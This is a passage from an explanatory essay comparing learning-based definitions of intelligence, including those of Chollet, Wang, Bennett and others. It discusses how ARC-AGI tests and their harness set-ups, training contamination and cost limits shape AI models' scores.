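Chollet defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires skill over a scope of tasks, given its priors, its experience and how difficult it is to generalize to those tasks. If two systems start with similar knowledge and get similar practice at unfamiliar tasks, the one that ends up more skilled is more intelligent.

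In AlphaZero's case, the "intelligent system" would be the training procedure, and the finished player would only be a "skill program" that it produced.

A system's intelligence over a scope is

*I* = the average, over all tasks *T* in the scope, of ω × θ × [the sum, over curricula *C*, of Pr(*C*) × *GD* / (*P* + *E*)]

- θ is the level of skill that counts as solving the task.
- ω is the value that the examiner places on reaching that level. Tasks that nobody cares about can have a value of zero.
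- *C* is a curriculum, meaning a course of training that brings the system up to level θ, and Pr(*C*) is its probability. If the system sometimes fails to reach θ, these probabilities add up to less than 1 and the score falls.
- *GD* is the generalization difficulty, from 0 to 1. It is high if the system has to behave very differently in the test from how it could have succeeded in training.
- *P* stands for priors, the share of the solution that the system contains before training, also from 0 to 1.
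- *E* is experience, the relevant new information that the system receives during training.

Chollet measures the last three with Kolmogorov complexity, the same measure of program length that Legg and Hutter use, which he writes as *H*. Let *Sol* be the shortest program that solves the task. *H*(*Sol* | *X*) is the length of the shortest program that can produce *Sol* with the help of *X*. Then

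- *P* = [*H*(*Sol*) − *H*(*Sol* | the initial system)] / *H*(*Sol*)
- *GD* = *H*(*Sol* | the initial system and the shortest program that does best in training) / *H*(*Sol*)
- *E* = [the sum, over all training steps, of *H*(*Sol* | the system at that step) − *H*(*Sol* | the system and the new data)] / *H*(*Sol*)

For example, if the solution takes 1,000 bits to write from scratch but only 900 with the help of the initial system, *P* is 0.1.

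Generalization difficulty is the least familiar of these. Suppose a program must label points on a line as true or false, and is trained on two points, −0.75 (false) and 0.15 (true). One of the shortest rules that fit these points is "true if above zero". In the test, the point −0.1 is true, so this rule fails. A longer program that stores the training points and copies the label of the nearest one gets it right. Chollet concludes that the simplest behaviour that worked in the past may leave a system badly prepared for the future. If the simplest behaviour from training also works in the test, the difficulty is zero and the task adds nothing to the score.

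Experience includes only information that is relevant to the task and new to the system. If a quick learner absorbs everything useful in the first ten steps of a 100-step course, only those ten steps count as experience. For a slow learner that needs the whole course, all 100 steps count.

In a simplified case with one task, three systems always reach a skill level of 0.9, and the examiner gives the task a value of 1.

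| System | Examples | Priors | Experience | Difficulty | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quick learner | 10 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Slow learner | 10,000 | 0.1 | 100 | 0.5 | 0.0045 |
| Answers built in | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The quick learner scores 0.9 × 0.5 / (0.1 + 0.4) = 0.9. The slow learner learns so little from each example that the next one still provides, on average, 1% of the solution, so 10,000 examples add up to an experience of 100. The system with built-in answers has the highest possible priors and nothing to generalize, so it scores zero, although all three would get the same mark on a test of skill.

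Chollet shows that, given unlimited data, even a very crude learner could master any video game. It could store every situation it has met and, in a new one, copy its response to the most similar. But storing more situations would not improve its ability to generalize, which depends on how it judges similarity.

Gurevich (2024), in *On a measure of intelligence*, likes the idea of skill-acquisition efficiency but finds the mathematics unconvincing. As with universal intelligence, changing the programming language can shift the complexities by up to a constant. This can distort Chollet's formula because it uses ratios, though Chollet treats the shift as harmless. Suppose the fraction for *GD* is 1/100, a difficulty of 0.01. In a language that adds a million bits to the top and bottom, it becomes 1,000,001 / 1,000,100, or almost 1. A very easy task is now rated almost as hard as possible, although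 the task is the same. This language is contrived, but the formula would be unusable even with a sensible one, because Kolmogorov complexity is uncomputable. Gurevich adds that no program can even approximate it to within a fixed margin.

The formula is therefore more useful for showing what to control for than for calculating scores. Chollet intends it as a guide for research and test design, and does not present it as the only correct definition.

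### Adapting with too little knowledge

Wang's definition of intelligence, adaptation with insufficient knowledge and resources, comes without a formula, but its terms have specific meanings. A system has sufficient knowledge for a problem if it knows a procedure that solves it perfectly. It has sufficient resources if it can afford the time and memory to run that procedure. Wang thinks an intelligent system normally lacks one or both, because it works under three conditions:

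- It is finite, so it has to manage a limited speed and memory.
- It works in real time. New tasks can arrive at any moment, and an answer loses value the longer it takes.
- It is open to any task or information it can take in, including information that contradicts its beliefs.

A program that puts a list of names in alphabetical order is not intelligent under Wang's definition. The programmer has stated the problem exactly and supplied a method that always works, and the computer has time to run it, so the program has nothing to adapt to. Wang calls this "computation". A problem can't be solved this way if nobody can state it exactly, if the system has no method for solving it, or if the method takes too long. In chess, for example, examining every possible continuation would give perfect play, but it would take any computer too long. A chess engine therefore has insufficient resources,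 but it isn't intelligent by this definition unless its play changes with its experience.

Wang argues that a system can solve a problem and still meet the condition of insufficient knowledge, because it didn't have enough knowledge when it started. The condition also describes the system's overall situation, so some of its tasks can still be easy.

Like Gignac and Szodorai, Chen objects that adaptation covers too much. Wang, like Colvin, avoids most of this problem by counting only changes that an individual makes in response to its own experience. In a survey of researchers and engineers cited by Chen, 56% agreed with Wang's definition, more than agreed with any of the eight others.

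For Wang, adaptation is an attempt that need not succeed. A system that adjusts to its past experience is adapting even if the world then changes and the adjustment makes things worse. This avoids penalising a system for bad luck, but it is hard to see how anyone could compare two systems by their attempts alone. *Defining Artificial Intelligence*, Matthew Crosby and Henry Shevlin's reply to Wang, gives more weight to success, which seems right.

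Wang did later propose measuring results, in *The Comparison and Measurement of Artificial Intelligence* (2022). The paper defines *S*(*t*) as a system's problem-solving score at time *t* and measures intelligence by *S*′(*t*), the rate at which the score rises. This does not quite match the earlier definition, because if a sudden change makes old lessons misleading, a system's score may fall even while it adapts as well as anything could. An examiner would have to average over many situations to avoid mistaking bad luck for a lack of intelligence.

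### NARS

Wang designed the Non-Axiomatic Reasoning System (NARS) to work in this way. *Conceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Singularity* describes how it stores knowledge as statements, such as "a robin is a type of bird", and gives each one two numbers. The frequency is the share of the evidence that supports the statement. The confidence is the amount of evidence divided by that amount plus a constant. Suppose NARS has nine pieces of evidence about whether birds can fly, eight for and one against, and the constant is 1. The frequency is 8/9, or about 0.89, and the confidence is 9/10. With 99 pieces of evidence the confidence would be 0.99, but it can never reach 1, so NARS can always revise its beliefs.

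NARS also draws conclusions that ordinary logic does not allow. If robins are birds and birds can fly, it deduces that robins can fly. If robins are birds and robins can fly, it takes this as some evidence that birds can fly, but with low confidence. It runs by repeating a short cycle:

1. It picks a concept from memory at random, favouring those with high priority.
2. It picks a task and a belief that both involve the concept, again favouring high priorities.
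3. It draws a conclusion from the two. This may answer a question or create a new task.
4. It raises or lowers the priorities according to how useful each item was.
5. It stores some of the new results and reports others to the user.

NARS seldom has time to compare a question with every relevant belief, so the priorities determine how it uses its time. Its memory keeps changing, and nobody resets it between questions. If a user asks the same question twice, NARS may repeat its answer or find a better one using something it has derived since.

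Whether something counts as computation in Wang's sense depends on what one treats as the problem. NARS has no fixed procedure for answering a particular question, because its answer depends on everything that has happened to it. But its programmers wrote its cycle in full, so a sceptic could say that NARS also runs a known algorithm. That is true if the problem is to turn a lifetime of inputs into a lifetime of outputs, and it may be true of a brain as well.

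NARS shows that a programmer can build a system to fit Wang's definition, but not that such a system learns especially well. *Conceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Singularity* describes many of NARS's abilities as preliminary.

### The artificial scientist

*What the F*ck Is Artificial General Intelligence?* (Bennett, 2025) builds on Wang's definition. One system is more adaptable than another if it can complete every task the other can, and more. Bennett says this comparison covers how fast a system adapts and how much energy it needs. That is true only if the tasks come with limits, as in learning to recognise a disease from 20 scans on a laptop. The comparison leaves many pairs of systems unranked, because each can do something the other can't.

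Bennett then defines an AGI as a system that adapts at least as generally as a human scientist. Such an "artificial scientist" would choose what to work on, plan useful experiments and carry them out. It would also learn about cause and effect, and balance seeking new knowledge against using what it already knew. This is a demanding test of learning, because a scientist often works on questions nobody has answered. It is still partly a standard of performance, since the system has to do what a scientist can do.

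Bennett criticises Chollet, as well as Legg and Hutter, for treating intelligence as a property of software alone. Let *f*₁ be the software, *f*₂ the hardware and *f*₃ the environment, including the people who judge the results. Success is then *f*₃(*f*₂(*f*₁)), so a change to *f*₂ or *f*₃ can change it even if the software stays the same. For example, a robot's program might learn quickly with a good camera but learn nothing if the camera is broken. Researchers therefore have good reason to report which hardware a system used in a test, but they can still compare two programs on the same hardware.

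Bennett also says, not quite fairly, that Chollet equates simplicity with generality. Chollet's example of the points on a line shows that the simplest rule can generalize badly, so the two largely agree here. Bennett recommends choosing the least restrictive rule that does the job rather than the shortest one, and reports that this improved the rate of generalization by 110–500% in experiments with binary arithmetic.

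### Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence

In February 2026, Goldfeder and colleagues proposed Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence (SAI), the ability to learn to beat humans at any human task and to learn useful tasks that humans cannot do. They measure progress towards SAI only by how fast a system learns new skills and tasks.

They say that their definition is closest to Chollet's, but they refuse to call such a system "general", and they see no need to keep comparing AI with people. A system that practises against itself can pass the human level without ever imitating a human. (They also argue that AI should specialize, which is a separate claim from the definition.)

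The definition and the measure can give different results. A system that became mediocre at any new task within a minute would learn very fast, but it would not have SAI because it would never exceed humans. One that took a century to surpass people at each task would meet the definition as written, yet score very poorly on speed. Goldfeder and colleagues also describe the central quantity as speed and efficiency "under realistic resource constraints", so they may want speed to be judged relative to the resources used.

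They restrict the extra tasks to useful ones because there are infinitely many useless ones, but admit that they "have not as of yet precisely defined utility". They mention economic value and agreement within society as possible standards, and say that the choice makes little difference to their argument. The choice could still change the results. Suppose one system quickly learns to trade shares but takes months to learn to care for the elderly, while another does the reverse. Investors and voters might well disagree about which is better at learning useful tasks. Chollet's formula does not solve this problem either, but it at least requires the examiner to write down a value, ω, for every task.

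### Skill per example, per hour or per chip

These definitions divide a gain in ability by different things. Chollet divides skill by information, which is roughly the number of useful examples plus whatever the system knew beforehand. Goldfeder and colleagues divide new skills by time. Wang's *S*′(*t*) is also a gain per unit of time, but for a system with fixed computing resources. When he compares two versions of NARS, he counts more efficient use of processing time and memory as a sign of greater intelligence, which is closer to skill per unit of computation.

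Suppose three systems with the same prior knowledge learn an unfamiliar board game to the same standard.

| System | Practice games | Hours | Computer chips | Chip-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 20 | 6 | 50 | 300 |
| Fast | 10,000 | 1 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Frugal | 500 | 10 | 1 | 10 |

Careful learns the most per game, Fast the most per hour and Frugal the most per chip-hour. Fast comes last on the other two measures. The ranking depends only on which measure is used, so people can disagree about it while agreeing on what each system did and what it would do if it learned the game again.

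The best choice depends on what is scarce. A hospital facing a new disease with 20 known patients needs a system like Careful, while a company with plenty of data and a deadline may prefer Fast. Chollet accepts that time, computation and energy can matter more in some settings, as can risk when practice is dangerous. He adds that a system that learns from less information often uses less energy and avoids risk too.

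Speed has a weakness as a measure of intelligence, because developers can increase it by buying more hardware. If they ran Fast on 2,000 chips, it might learn the game in half an hour using the same method of learning. Chollet made a similar complaint about skill, which developers could increase by giving a system more data. Bennett could reply that the hardware is part of the system, so a system with more chips really is more adaptable. That position is consistent, but it implies that a company can make its AI more intelligent by renting a bigger data centre.

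Chen points out a problem for all these measures, which is that a learner's speed can change along the way. One student may learn quickly at first and slow down after mastering 90% of a subject, while another starts slowly but learns the last part faster, so neither is simply the faster learner. Chollet avoids the ambiguity by comparing systems at a fixed level of skill, but someone has to choose that level, and the choice can change the result. The first student may reach 90% sooner, while the second reaches 99% sooner.

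### A learner that has finished

Suppose a system has mastered every task in the scope and stopped learning. A definition based on its current rate of gain in ability gives it a score of zero. It seems absurd for this system to get the same score as an object that can neither do the tasks nor learn them.

Wang accepts part of this conclusion. He would say that the system is highly skilled, but that skill is different from intelligence. He would also doubt that any system could be in this position, because an open environment keeps producing new tasks.

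Under Chollet's formula, the score depends on which version of the system the examiner treats as the initial one. If it is the version from before training, the score reflects how efficiently the system learned, and it does not fall when the learning stops. If it is the finished version, its priors are 1 and its generalization difficulty is 0 on every task, so it scores zero, as does the system with built-in answers. Under SAI's measure, there would be no new tasks on which to time the system.

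Much of the absurdity disappears if we distinguish a system that isn't learning from one that can't learn. Given a new task, one system that has finished learning might master it in minutes, while another might never improve. A sensible learning-based definition would rate the first system highly, because a system can have the ability to learn without currently using it, just as a sprinter is still fast when asleep. The second system would still score zero, however much it could already do.

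Djordjevic (2026), in *Intelligence as Useful Structure*, deals with this case by measuring a stock and a rate separately. The stock, *C*ᵤ, is the useful information stored in a system:

*C*ᵤ = *I*(*M*; *Z* | *H*)

*M* is the system's internal state, and *Z* is whatever it needs to predict or control in order to survive or reach its goals. *H* is what it has observed so far, and here *I* stands for the information that *M* provides about *Z* beyond what *H* already provides. The rate is the gain in this stock divided by the energy that the system uses up while learning:

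*I*(eff) = Δ*C*ᵤ / *W*

A trained system that has stopped learning has a Δ*C*ᵤ of zero. Djordjevic says this means "zero current acquisition efficiency, not zero intelligence", because the system keeps its stock. A third quantity, adaptive reach, is the system's average chance of success across a range of environments, so it measures performance.

Djordjevic illustrates the difference with three simple agents. In each of eight rounds, an agent sees two bits. One determines which action succeeds, and the other is irrelevant. The rule learner stores only the relevant bit, the lookup table stores all four combinations, and the noise memorizer stores only the irrelevant bit. *W*, the theoretical minimum energy for the operations involved, is 16 units for the rule learner and the noise memorizer and 24 for the lookup table.

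| Agent | Useful stock (bits) | Gain per unit of energy | Accuracy in training | Adaptive reach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule learner | 1 | 0.0625 | 100% | 1.00 |
| Lookup table | 1 | 0.0417 | 100% | 0.54 |
| Noise memorizer | 0 | 0 | 50% | 0.00 |

The rule learner and the table have the same stock and the same accuracy in training, but the table used more energy and performs much worse when the environment contains more irrelevant bits. Once training ends, all three have a rate of zero, and the other differences remain.

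The example is tiny, and Djordjevic acknowledges that nobody has a general way to estimate *C*ᵤ for a real system. Somebody also has to decide which goals make information useful, a question Goldfeder and colleagues left open. But the distinction between a stock and a rate does not depend on these details. A stock can be large while the rate is zero, as with a retired millionaire who has no income.

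Distinguishing the rate of learning from the stock of what has been learned also helps with another of Chen's objections. Chen cites evidence that children are better learners than adults, and argues that on a learning-based definition people would become less intelligent as they grow up. If the evidence holds across most tasks, children have the higher rate and adults have the larger stock. Which of these to call "intelligence" is mostly a question about words, but the size of the stock is not enough to predict whether an adult, or a finished AI system, could still cope if the world changed.

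### What does a language model already know?

Prior knowledge is the hardest quantity to measure in practice, and Chollet admits that quantifying it fully would generally be impractical. A model trained on much of the internet may have read the rules of a supposedly new game, or of a dozen similar ones.

It is unclear whether the internet text used in training counts as priors or experience. It is experience if the system being measured is the untrained network together with its training procedure, but part of the priors if the system is the trained model that people use. This choice can change the score greatly, even though Chollet's formula adds priors and experience together.

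The slow learner scored 0.0045 after 10,000 examples. Suppose an examiner first sees it after 9,990 of them, when it contains 40% of the solution, and the last ten examples supply another 10%. Its priors are now 0.4, its experience is 0.1, and the difficulty could still be 0.5. The score is 0.9 × 0.5 / 0.5 = 0.9, the same as the quick learner's. The long training now counts for very little, because priors can never exceed 1, however much data it took to acquire them. Someone who tests a trained language model with ten examples is in much the same position.

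Both scores can be informative. A user who wants to teach a trained model a new job cares how quickly it learns that job, and has no reason to lower its score for the data it was trained on earlier. A researcher comparing training methods needs to count all the data. The user's score leaves out the earlier data, so it doesn't show that the training method learns efficiently.

Chollet thinks only a system's prior knowledge about the world should count against it. He exempts assumptions about how to learn, such as expecting causes to have effects, because he thinks they are part of intelligence itself. But he concedes that the boundary is partly subjective. It is especially unclear for a language model, which may pick up facts and ways of learning from the same text.

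Chollet's practical solution is to compare only systems with similar priors, using tasks that need very little knowledge. He suggests relying on four kinds of knowledge that people seem to have from birth or soon after: knowledge of objects, agents with goals, small numbers, and basic geometry. The tasks should not involve language or anything else that people have to be taught. Chollet adds that nobody should use such a test on an AI with more extensive priors, which, taken literally, would rule out every large language model. The test is still informative about these models if their extra knowledge doesn't help with the tasks, and Chollet tried to ensure this in his own test, ARC-AGI, by using puzzles made of coloured grids.

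## Can learning ability be tested, and how do current systems score?

Chollet designed the ARC-AGI test alongside his definition. The first two of its three versions consist of puzzles, and the third consists of games. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, up to 30 by 30 cells, and the same unstated rule turns the first grid of every pair into the second. The solver has to work out the rule and draw the missing second grid of a new pair.

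Suppose the first grid of one pair contains a hollow red square and a single blue cell elsewhere. In the second grid, the square is filled with blue and the single cell is gone. Another pair shows the same change with a larger square and a green cell. The new grid has two hollow squares, one near a yellow cell and the other near a grey one. No example had two squares, but most people would fill each square with the colour of the nearer cell. A program that had only stored "fill the square with blue" would fail.

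*ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026), the paper that introduced the third version, reports that people take about 30 seconds on a puzzle from version 1 (2019) and about five minutes on one from version 2 (March 2025). Version 2 puzzles often combine several rules, but each was solved by at least two untrained members of the public, according to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), so impossible puzzles can't explain a system's failure. Chollet co-founded the foundation, which runs the tests and a yearly competition under the name ARC Prize.

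These puzzles resemble a test of fluid ability more than a test of learning, because the solver sees all the evidence at once and gets no feedback or practice.

### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, from March 2026, adds the practice. The player sees a 64-by-64 grid in up to 16 colours, and can press up to five keys, click on a cell or undo a move. Nobody explains what the keys do, which cells the player controls or how to win. Each game has at least six levels. The first is so easy that random moves sometimes complete it, and later levels combine what the player has learned so far. The designers assume players have roughly the basic knowledge that Chollet listed, plus some intuitive physics such as bouncing. They avoid letters, numbers and pictures of real things.

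One of the games, tu93, resembles a maze with guards and moving patrols. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes how Astra played it using software that let it write and run code. Astra began with a navigation program, then added rules for combat and a program to model the patrols' movements. Another program compared predictions with what happened, so that Astra could correct its understanding of the game. The people who tested the games had no such tools, but Astra also does well without them. In runs without code, it kept terse notes, such as "Turn 5: P=(24,20), empty, facing west".

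The score depends on how many actions the player needs. About 500 members of the public tried the games before the launch, and the baseline for a level, *h*, is the median number of actions among the people who completed it. A system that needs *a* actions gets

level score = (*h* / *a*)²

If the baseline is 20 actions, a system that takes 20 gets full marks. One that takes 40 gets 25%, as *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) points out, and one that takes 200 gets 1%. Later levels count for more, an unfinished level earns nothing, and beating the baseline earns little or no extra credit.

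An ordinary person therefore scores below 100%. Although people solved every game, not everyone solved all of them, and those who needed more actions than the baseline lost marks. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from the official logs that the average human tester scored 48% on the public games.

The number of actions roughly measures how much experience the player had of the game, so this is one of the few tests that apply a learning-based definition fairly directly. The foundation goes further and treats this number as a single measure of data, time, computing power and risk. It is a reasonable stand-in for data and risk, but not for computing power, because a system can save actions by thinking for an hour before each move, and the score doesn't count that thinking.

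### From 20% to full marks

Progress on version 1 was slow for years. The winner of a 2020 competition solved about 20% of the hidden puzzles by trying out combinations of hand-written operations. During the 2024 competition, the best score rose from 33% to 55.5% (ARC Prize, 2024). The main breakthrough that year was test-time training, which updates a model's weights during the test using the puzzles' examples. OpenAI's o1 and o3 models then made progress with a different method, reasoning at length before answering.

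Systems improved faster on version 2. The winning entry of 2025 scored 24%, and by December of that year ARC Prize had verified 37.6% for Anthropic's Opus 4.5 and 54% for a system that Poetiq built around Google's Gemini 3 Pro. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Yi-Chia Chen won the competition a year later with 91.25%, and that three other teams also passed 85%.

On version 3, the best verified score for a leading model at the launch in March 2026 was 0.51%. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* then gave 0.43% for GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Opus 4.7. In July GPT-5.6 Sol reached 7.8%, and in September GPT-6 Astra reached 62.7%. All of these models used ARC Prize's standard set-up. Astra also played in a set-up that preserved its reasoning between requests, and there it scored 99.9%. Later models show the same kind of gap:

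| Model | Standard set-up | Reasoning preserved |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |

Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 leads in the standard set-up with 81.2%, so the ranking of the best models depends on the set-up. Many news reports compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, although the two scores come from different set-ups. *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* admits that TNW's own coverage did this too. The fair comparison is the rise from 7.8% to 62.7%, which is still very large for two months.

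Astra also learned the games with less experience than people needed. With its reasoning preserved and its effort setting at the maximum, it took fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. That run scored 98.6%, while the 99.9% score came from a run with a lower effort setting. The baseline excludes everyone who gave up on a level, so Astra was compared with fairly successful players.

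People are well ahead on cost. ARC Prize paid its testers roughly $12.78 per game they attempted, before bonuses, and estimates that a brain would use less than a tenth of a cent of electricity per game. Astra's run cost $18,817. Neither human figure allows a clean comparison, because most of the testers' pay was for their time, but the gap does show that a learner can be careful without being frugal, as in the board-game example.

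*Beyond Answers, Traces, and Efficiency* (2026) warns that a system that needs as few actions as a person may not have the same underlying ability to adapt. A more direct test would be to change something relevant and check whether the system's reasoning changes to match. In tu93, for instance, an examiner could reverse the patrols halfway through a level and count how many moves Astra wasted before it adjusted.

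### Why does one model have two scores?

A harness is the software that connects a model to a test and controls what the model sees before each move. ARC Prize's standard harness carries forward any notes the model writes. The other harness, the Provider Adapter, also preserves the model's private reasoning and condenses long histories, a step OpenAI calls compaction.

OpenAI had investigated the effect in July with GPT-5.6 Sol. The official harness at the time discarded the model's private reasoning after every action. The model could still see its past moves and some brief notes, but not the plans and guesses behind them, so it had to work out the game again each turn. The harness also dropped the oldest moves once the history passed 175,000 characters. When OpenAI preserved the reasoning and used compaction instead of dropping old moves, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3%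 to 38.3%, and it produced a sixth as much text.

Sol's weights were the same in both runs, so better training cannot explain the extra 25 points. Sol could work out more of the rules than its first score suggested, but it kept losing them. Some of the gain may have another cause, since OpenAI trains its models to work with their earlier reasoning in view, and the official harness put Sol in unfamiliar conditions.

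Memory helped Astra more than extended reasoning did. Astra scored 96.7% in the adapter without extended reasoning, but only 62.7% in the standard harness with maximum reasoning, and the second run cost more. Bennett's argument that intelligence does not belong to software alone applies here, because the score measures the model together with the memory that the harness gives it.

ARC Prize now publishes results from both the standard harness and the adapter. It thinks a future AGI should be able to solve the games in the standard harness, which also tests every company's model under the same conditions. The adapter shows what a model can do with the memory its developer designed for it. The adapter seems fairer for comparing models with people, because the human testers had no notebook but kept their train of thought from one move to the next.

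A harness can also do some of the work itself. *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, by Zeng, Wang and colleagues, describes one that makes a model write each game's rules as a program, test the program against what has happened, and use it to plan. Using Claude models with unchanged weights, they scored about 99% on the public games in July, when Sol's official score on those games was 13.3%. They reran the games that went badly with a second model and kept the better result. The harness contains no solutions, but it supplies a method of investigation that the model might not have adopted by itself.

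Responding to OpenAI's results, Chollet said that developers may use general settings available to every customer, but not harnesses built to solve the benchmark or containing knowledge of its format, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. This is a sensible rule for measuring a model, although a company that only wants to solve the games has no reason to follow it.

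Models taking ARC-AGI-3 receive each frame as text, a long grid of numbers, and a good memory does not help a model that misreads the grid. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* argues that perception matters more than planning for success on the test. If so, some of the early low scores may reflect trouble seeing shapes in numbers rather than slow learning.

### Is it learning if the weights stay the same?

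Astra's weights did not change while it played. Everything it found out about a game was in its context, the text it could see at the time. Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, and others who stress continual learning hold that such a model does not learn after deployment and only applies what it learned in training. They contrast this with an animal, which keeps learning from experience throughout its life.

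The opposing view is that adapting within a session is learning. Astra had no way of knowing how patrols move when it started tu93, but it found out by watching them, and this improved its play. *ARC-AGI-3* supports this view, saying that models which only retrieve patterns from their training have almost no fluid intelligence, while models that adapt during the test have some.

Most learning-based definitions support the second view. Chollet's formula counts new information that leads to skill and has no term for weights, and Wang's rate *S*′(*t*) is positive whenever experience raises the score. Block's machine also seemed to improve during a conversation, but only because its programmers had stored the improvement in advance. Astra's developers could not have stored its responses to games they had never seen.

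Both sides can agree that Astra's weights are fixed, that it improves during a game, and that it keeps none of that improvement in a new session with an empty context. They disagree partly about whether to call this "learning". They also disagree about the factual question of whether a system that improves only in this way could build up expertise over months, as an apprentice does.

In OpenAI's 2026 test, Sol retained what it had learned only while that information remained in its context, and compaction made it last longer. Alexis Fox and co-authors, who won first place in the competition's paper track, gave a model a complete history of what it had seen and done and let it search that history with code. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a system that used files instead. Each agent tested guesses about a game with short bursts of actions,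 then saved confirmed rules, rejected guesses and reusable scripts to files that remained available when the context filled up and a new one began. The system scored 75.56 on the ARC-AGI-3 public leaderboard without training any weights on the test games.

Learning without weight changes can therefore outlast a single context. But Frieder's whole run took nine hours, and people need only about 20 minutes for a game. A model that remembers level 1 when it reaches level 6 might still fail at a job that takes a year to learn. An examiner could test this by teaching a model a game on Monday, giving it dozens of others during the week, and retesting it on the first game on Friday. ARC-AGI-3 does not do this because it is designed to measure a player's first contact with a game.

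Systems that change their weights have not shown a clear advantage on these tests. Test-time training won in 2024 and again in 2025, when the winning model had 4 billion parameters. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026) reports that the best AI system in a 2025 preview of ARC-AGI-3 was a fairly simple neural network that used reinforcement learning and scored 12.58%. Frieder's agents, which write programs and revise them, later scored 87.22 on the public leaderboard for ARC-AGI-2. But Frieder's model has 176 billion parameters and came a year later, so this comparison can't show which way of learning is better. An experiment to find out would have to give one model the same examples twice, once in its context and once as training data.

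Changing the weights lets the model keep what it learns without rereading notes, but further training can damage its older abilities.

### Can developers train for a test of learning?

As with an IQ test, practice can turn a test of learning into a test of skill. A model that has trained on a million similar puzzles may recognise the type of rule at once and have little left to learn.

Chollet tried to prevent this by making each puzzle unlike the others and keeping the official test puzzles secret. These measures stop a model from memorising the answers, but it can still practise on similar puzzles. *ARC-AGI-3* describes a simple way to do this. A developer asks a model to invent similar puzzles and solve them, checks the solutions with a program, trains the model on the reasoning that worked, and repeats the process, perhaps with millions of puzzles.

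The foundation believes that something like this happened with versions 1 and 2, whether or not the companies intended it. It cites the reasoning of Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think as evidence. ARC-AGI's files store colours as numbers, and the foundation's instructions to the model mentioned neither the test's name nor which number stood for which colour, but Gemini correctly wrote "Green (3)" and "Magenta (6)". Its training data clearly included ARC-AGI material, but this does not show how much of its score came from practice and how much from reasoning about each new puzzle.

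Practice could also make a model better at learning in general, and then it should do well on unfamiliar tests too. When version 3 appeared, the leading models all scored below 1%, although some of their predecessors had done fairly well on version 2. This looks like strong evidence that their skill at puzzles did not transfer. OpenAI's experiment weakens that evidence somewhat, because it showed that the harness had lowered the models' scores, but Sol still reached only 38.3% with its memory preserved.

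For version 3, the designers made the test harder to practise for. They tried to avoid resemblances to existing video games and checked that the new games differed from one another. In one check, they looked for a single program that could solve two games and was less than half as long as two separate solutions combined, which would mean the games were probably too similar. They also argue that hidden games should now differ in kind from the public ones. This seems to have had some effect, since ARC Prize mentions a prize-winning entrant who found that results on the public games did not reliably predict results on the leaderboard.

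Hidden games will not stay unfamiliar forever. To test a commercial model, ARC Prize has to send the games to the company's computers, so it uses a "semi-private" set and keeps another set fully private for the competition. Any developer can also study the public games and generate thousands more in the same format. Astra's 99.9% is good evidence that it can learn new games of this type very quickly, but the score alone can't show how much practice on similar games helped. ARC Prize points out that the games are predictable and closed-ended, unlike most of the real world. Its next test, ARC-AGI-4, planned for early 2027, is supposed to require new ideas.

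Systems can also raise their scores by trying huge numbers of possible answers during the test, which cost limits restrict. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* gives a budget of $50 for the competition's 120 puzzles, or about 42 cents each. Poetiq's 54% in 2025 cost $30 a puzzle, about 70 times as much. Competition entries must also run without an internet connection, so they can't pass the work to a larger model elsewhere.

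These limits cover only the test. Frieder's agents played ARC-AGI-3 on a single graphics card, but they relied on a large model that somebody else had already paid to train, and the budget excludes that expense. A stricter approach is to start with an untrained model. Vakde, in *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*, trained a small one from scratch in an hour and a half, using about 1,000 puzzles with the test answers removed. It scored 44% on the public puzzles of version 1, but only 7% on version 2. In 2026, another model trained from scratch, with 76 million parameters, scored 35.69% on the public leaderboard for version 2. Both models scored far below the winners, but their results are better evidence of learning from little data, because they learned almost everything from the puzzles.

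## How general can one system be, and does a specialist always beat it?

On the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, Frieder's agents, which ran on a large language model, scored far higher than a small model trained almost entirely on the puzzles. The generalist beat the specialist here, but it had about 2,300 times as many parameters. Goldfeder and colleagues argue that specialists normally win when resources are limited, and that developers should stop treating generality as the goal.

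Researchers use "general" in at least three senses. Hassabis means that a system could learn anything computable if it had enough time, memory and data. Most definitions of AGI require a system to handle the range of tasks that people can. In the third sense, a system is general if it performs equally well across a stated set of tasks, even if it does them all badly. The six-year-old who learns a card game in an afternoon may be general in Hassabis's sense, but can't yet do most adult work. A phone assistant that is equally bad at setting alarms, translating short phrases and answering simple questions is general in the third sense, but doesn't meet most definitions of AGI.

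*On the Differences between Human and Machine Intelligence* (Yampolskiy, 2021) sets a much higher standard, under which an agent is general only if it can learn anything that any other agent can learn. People don't meet this standard. Programs can predict from a photograph of someone's retina whether they smoke, or work out a password from the sound of typing, and Yampolskiy thinks unaided people are unlikely ever to learn such things. An AGI in this sense would already be a superintelligence. Yampolskiy concludes from these definitions that AI would go from AGI to superintelligence in a sudden jump. But we can't work out from a definition how long a human-level system would take to become much better.

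### Measuring generality separately from ability

Hernández-Orallo, Loe and colleagues (2021), in *General intelligence disentangled via a generality metric for natural and artificial intelligence*, measure a system's generality separately from its capability. In their example, two systems take six tests of four questions each, and both average 0.625. When the questions are sorted by difficulty, the second system looks more general, because it answers the easy questions and misses the hard ones. The first is about as unreliable on easy questions as on hard ones, and it gets every question in one subject wrong. The first looks more general when the results are grouped by test, because it gets something right on every test while the second fails two completely.

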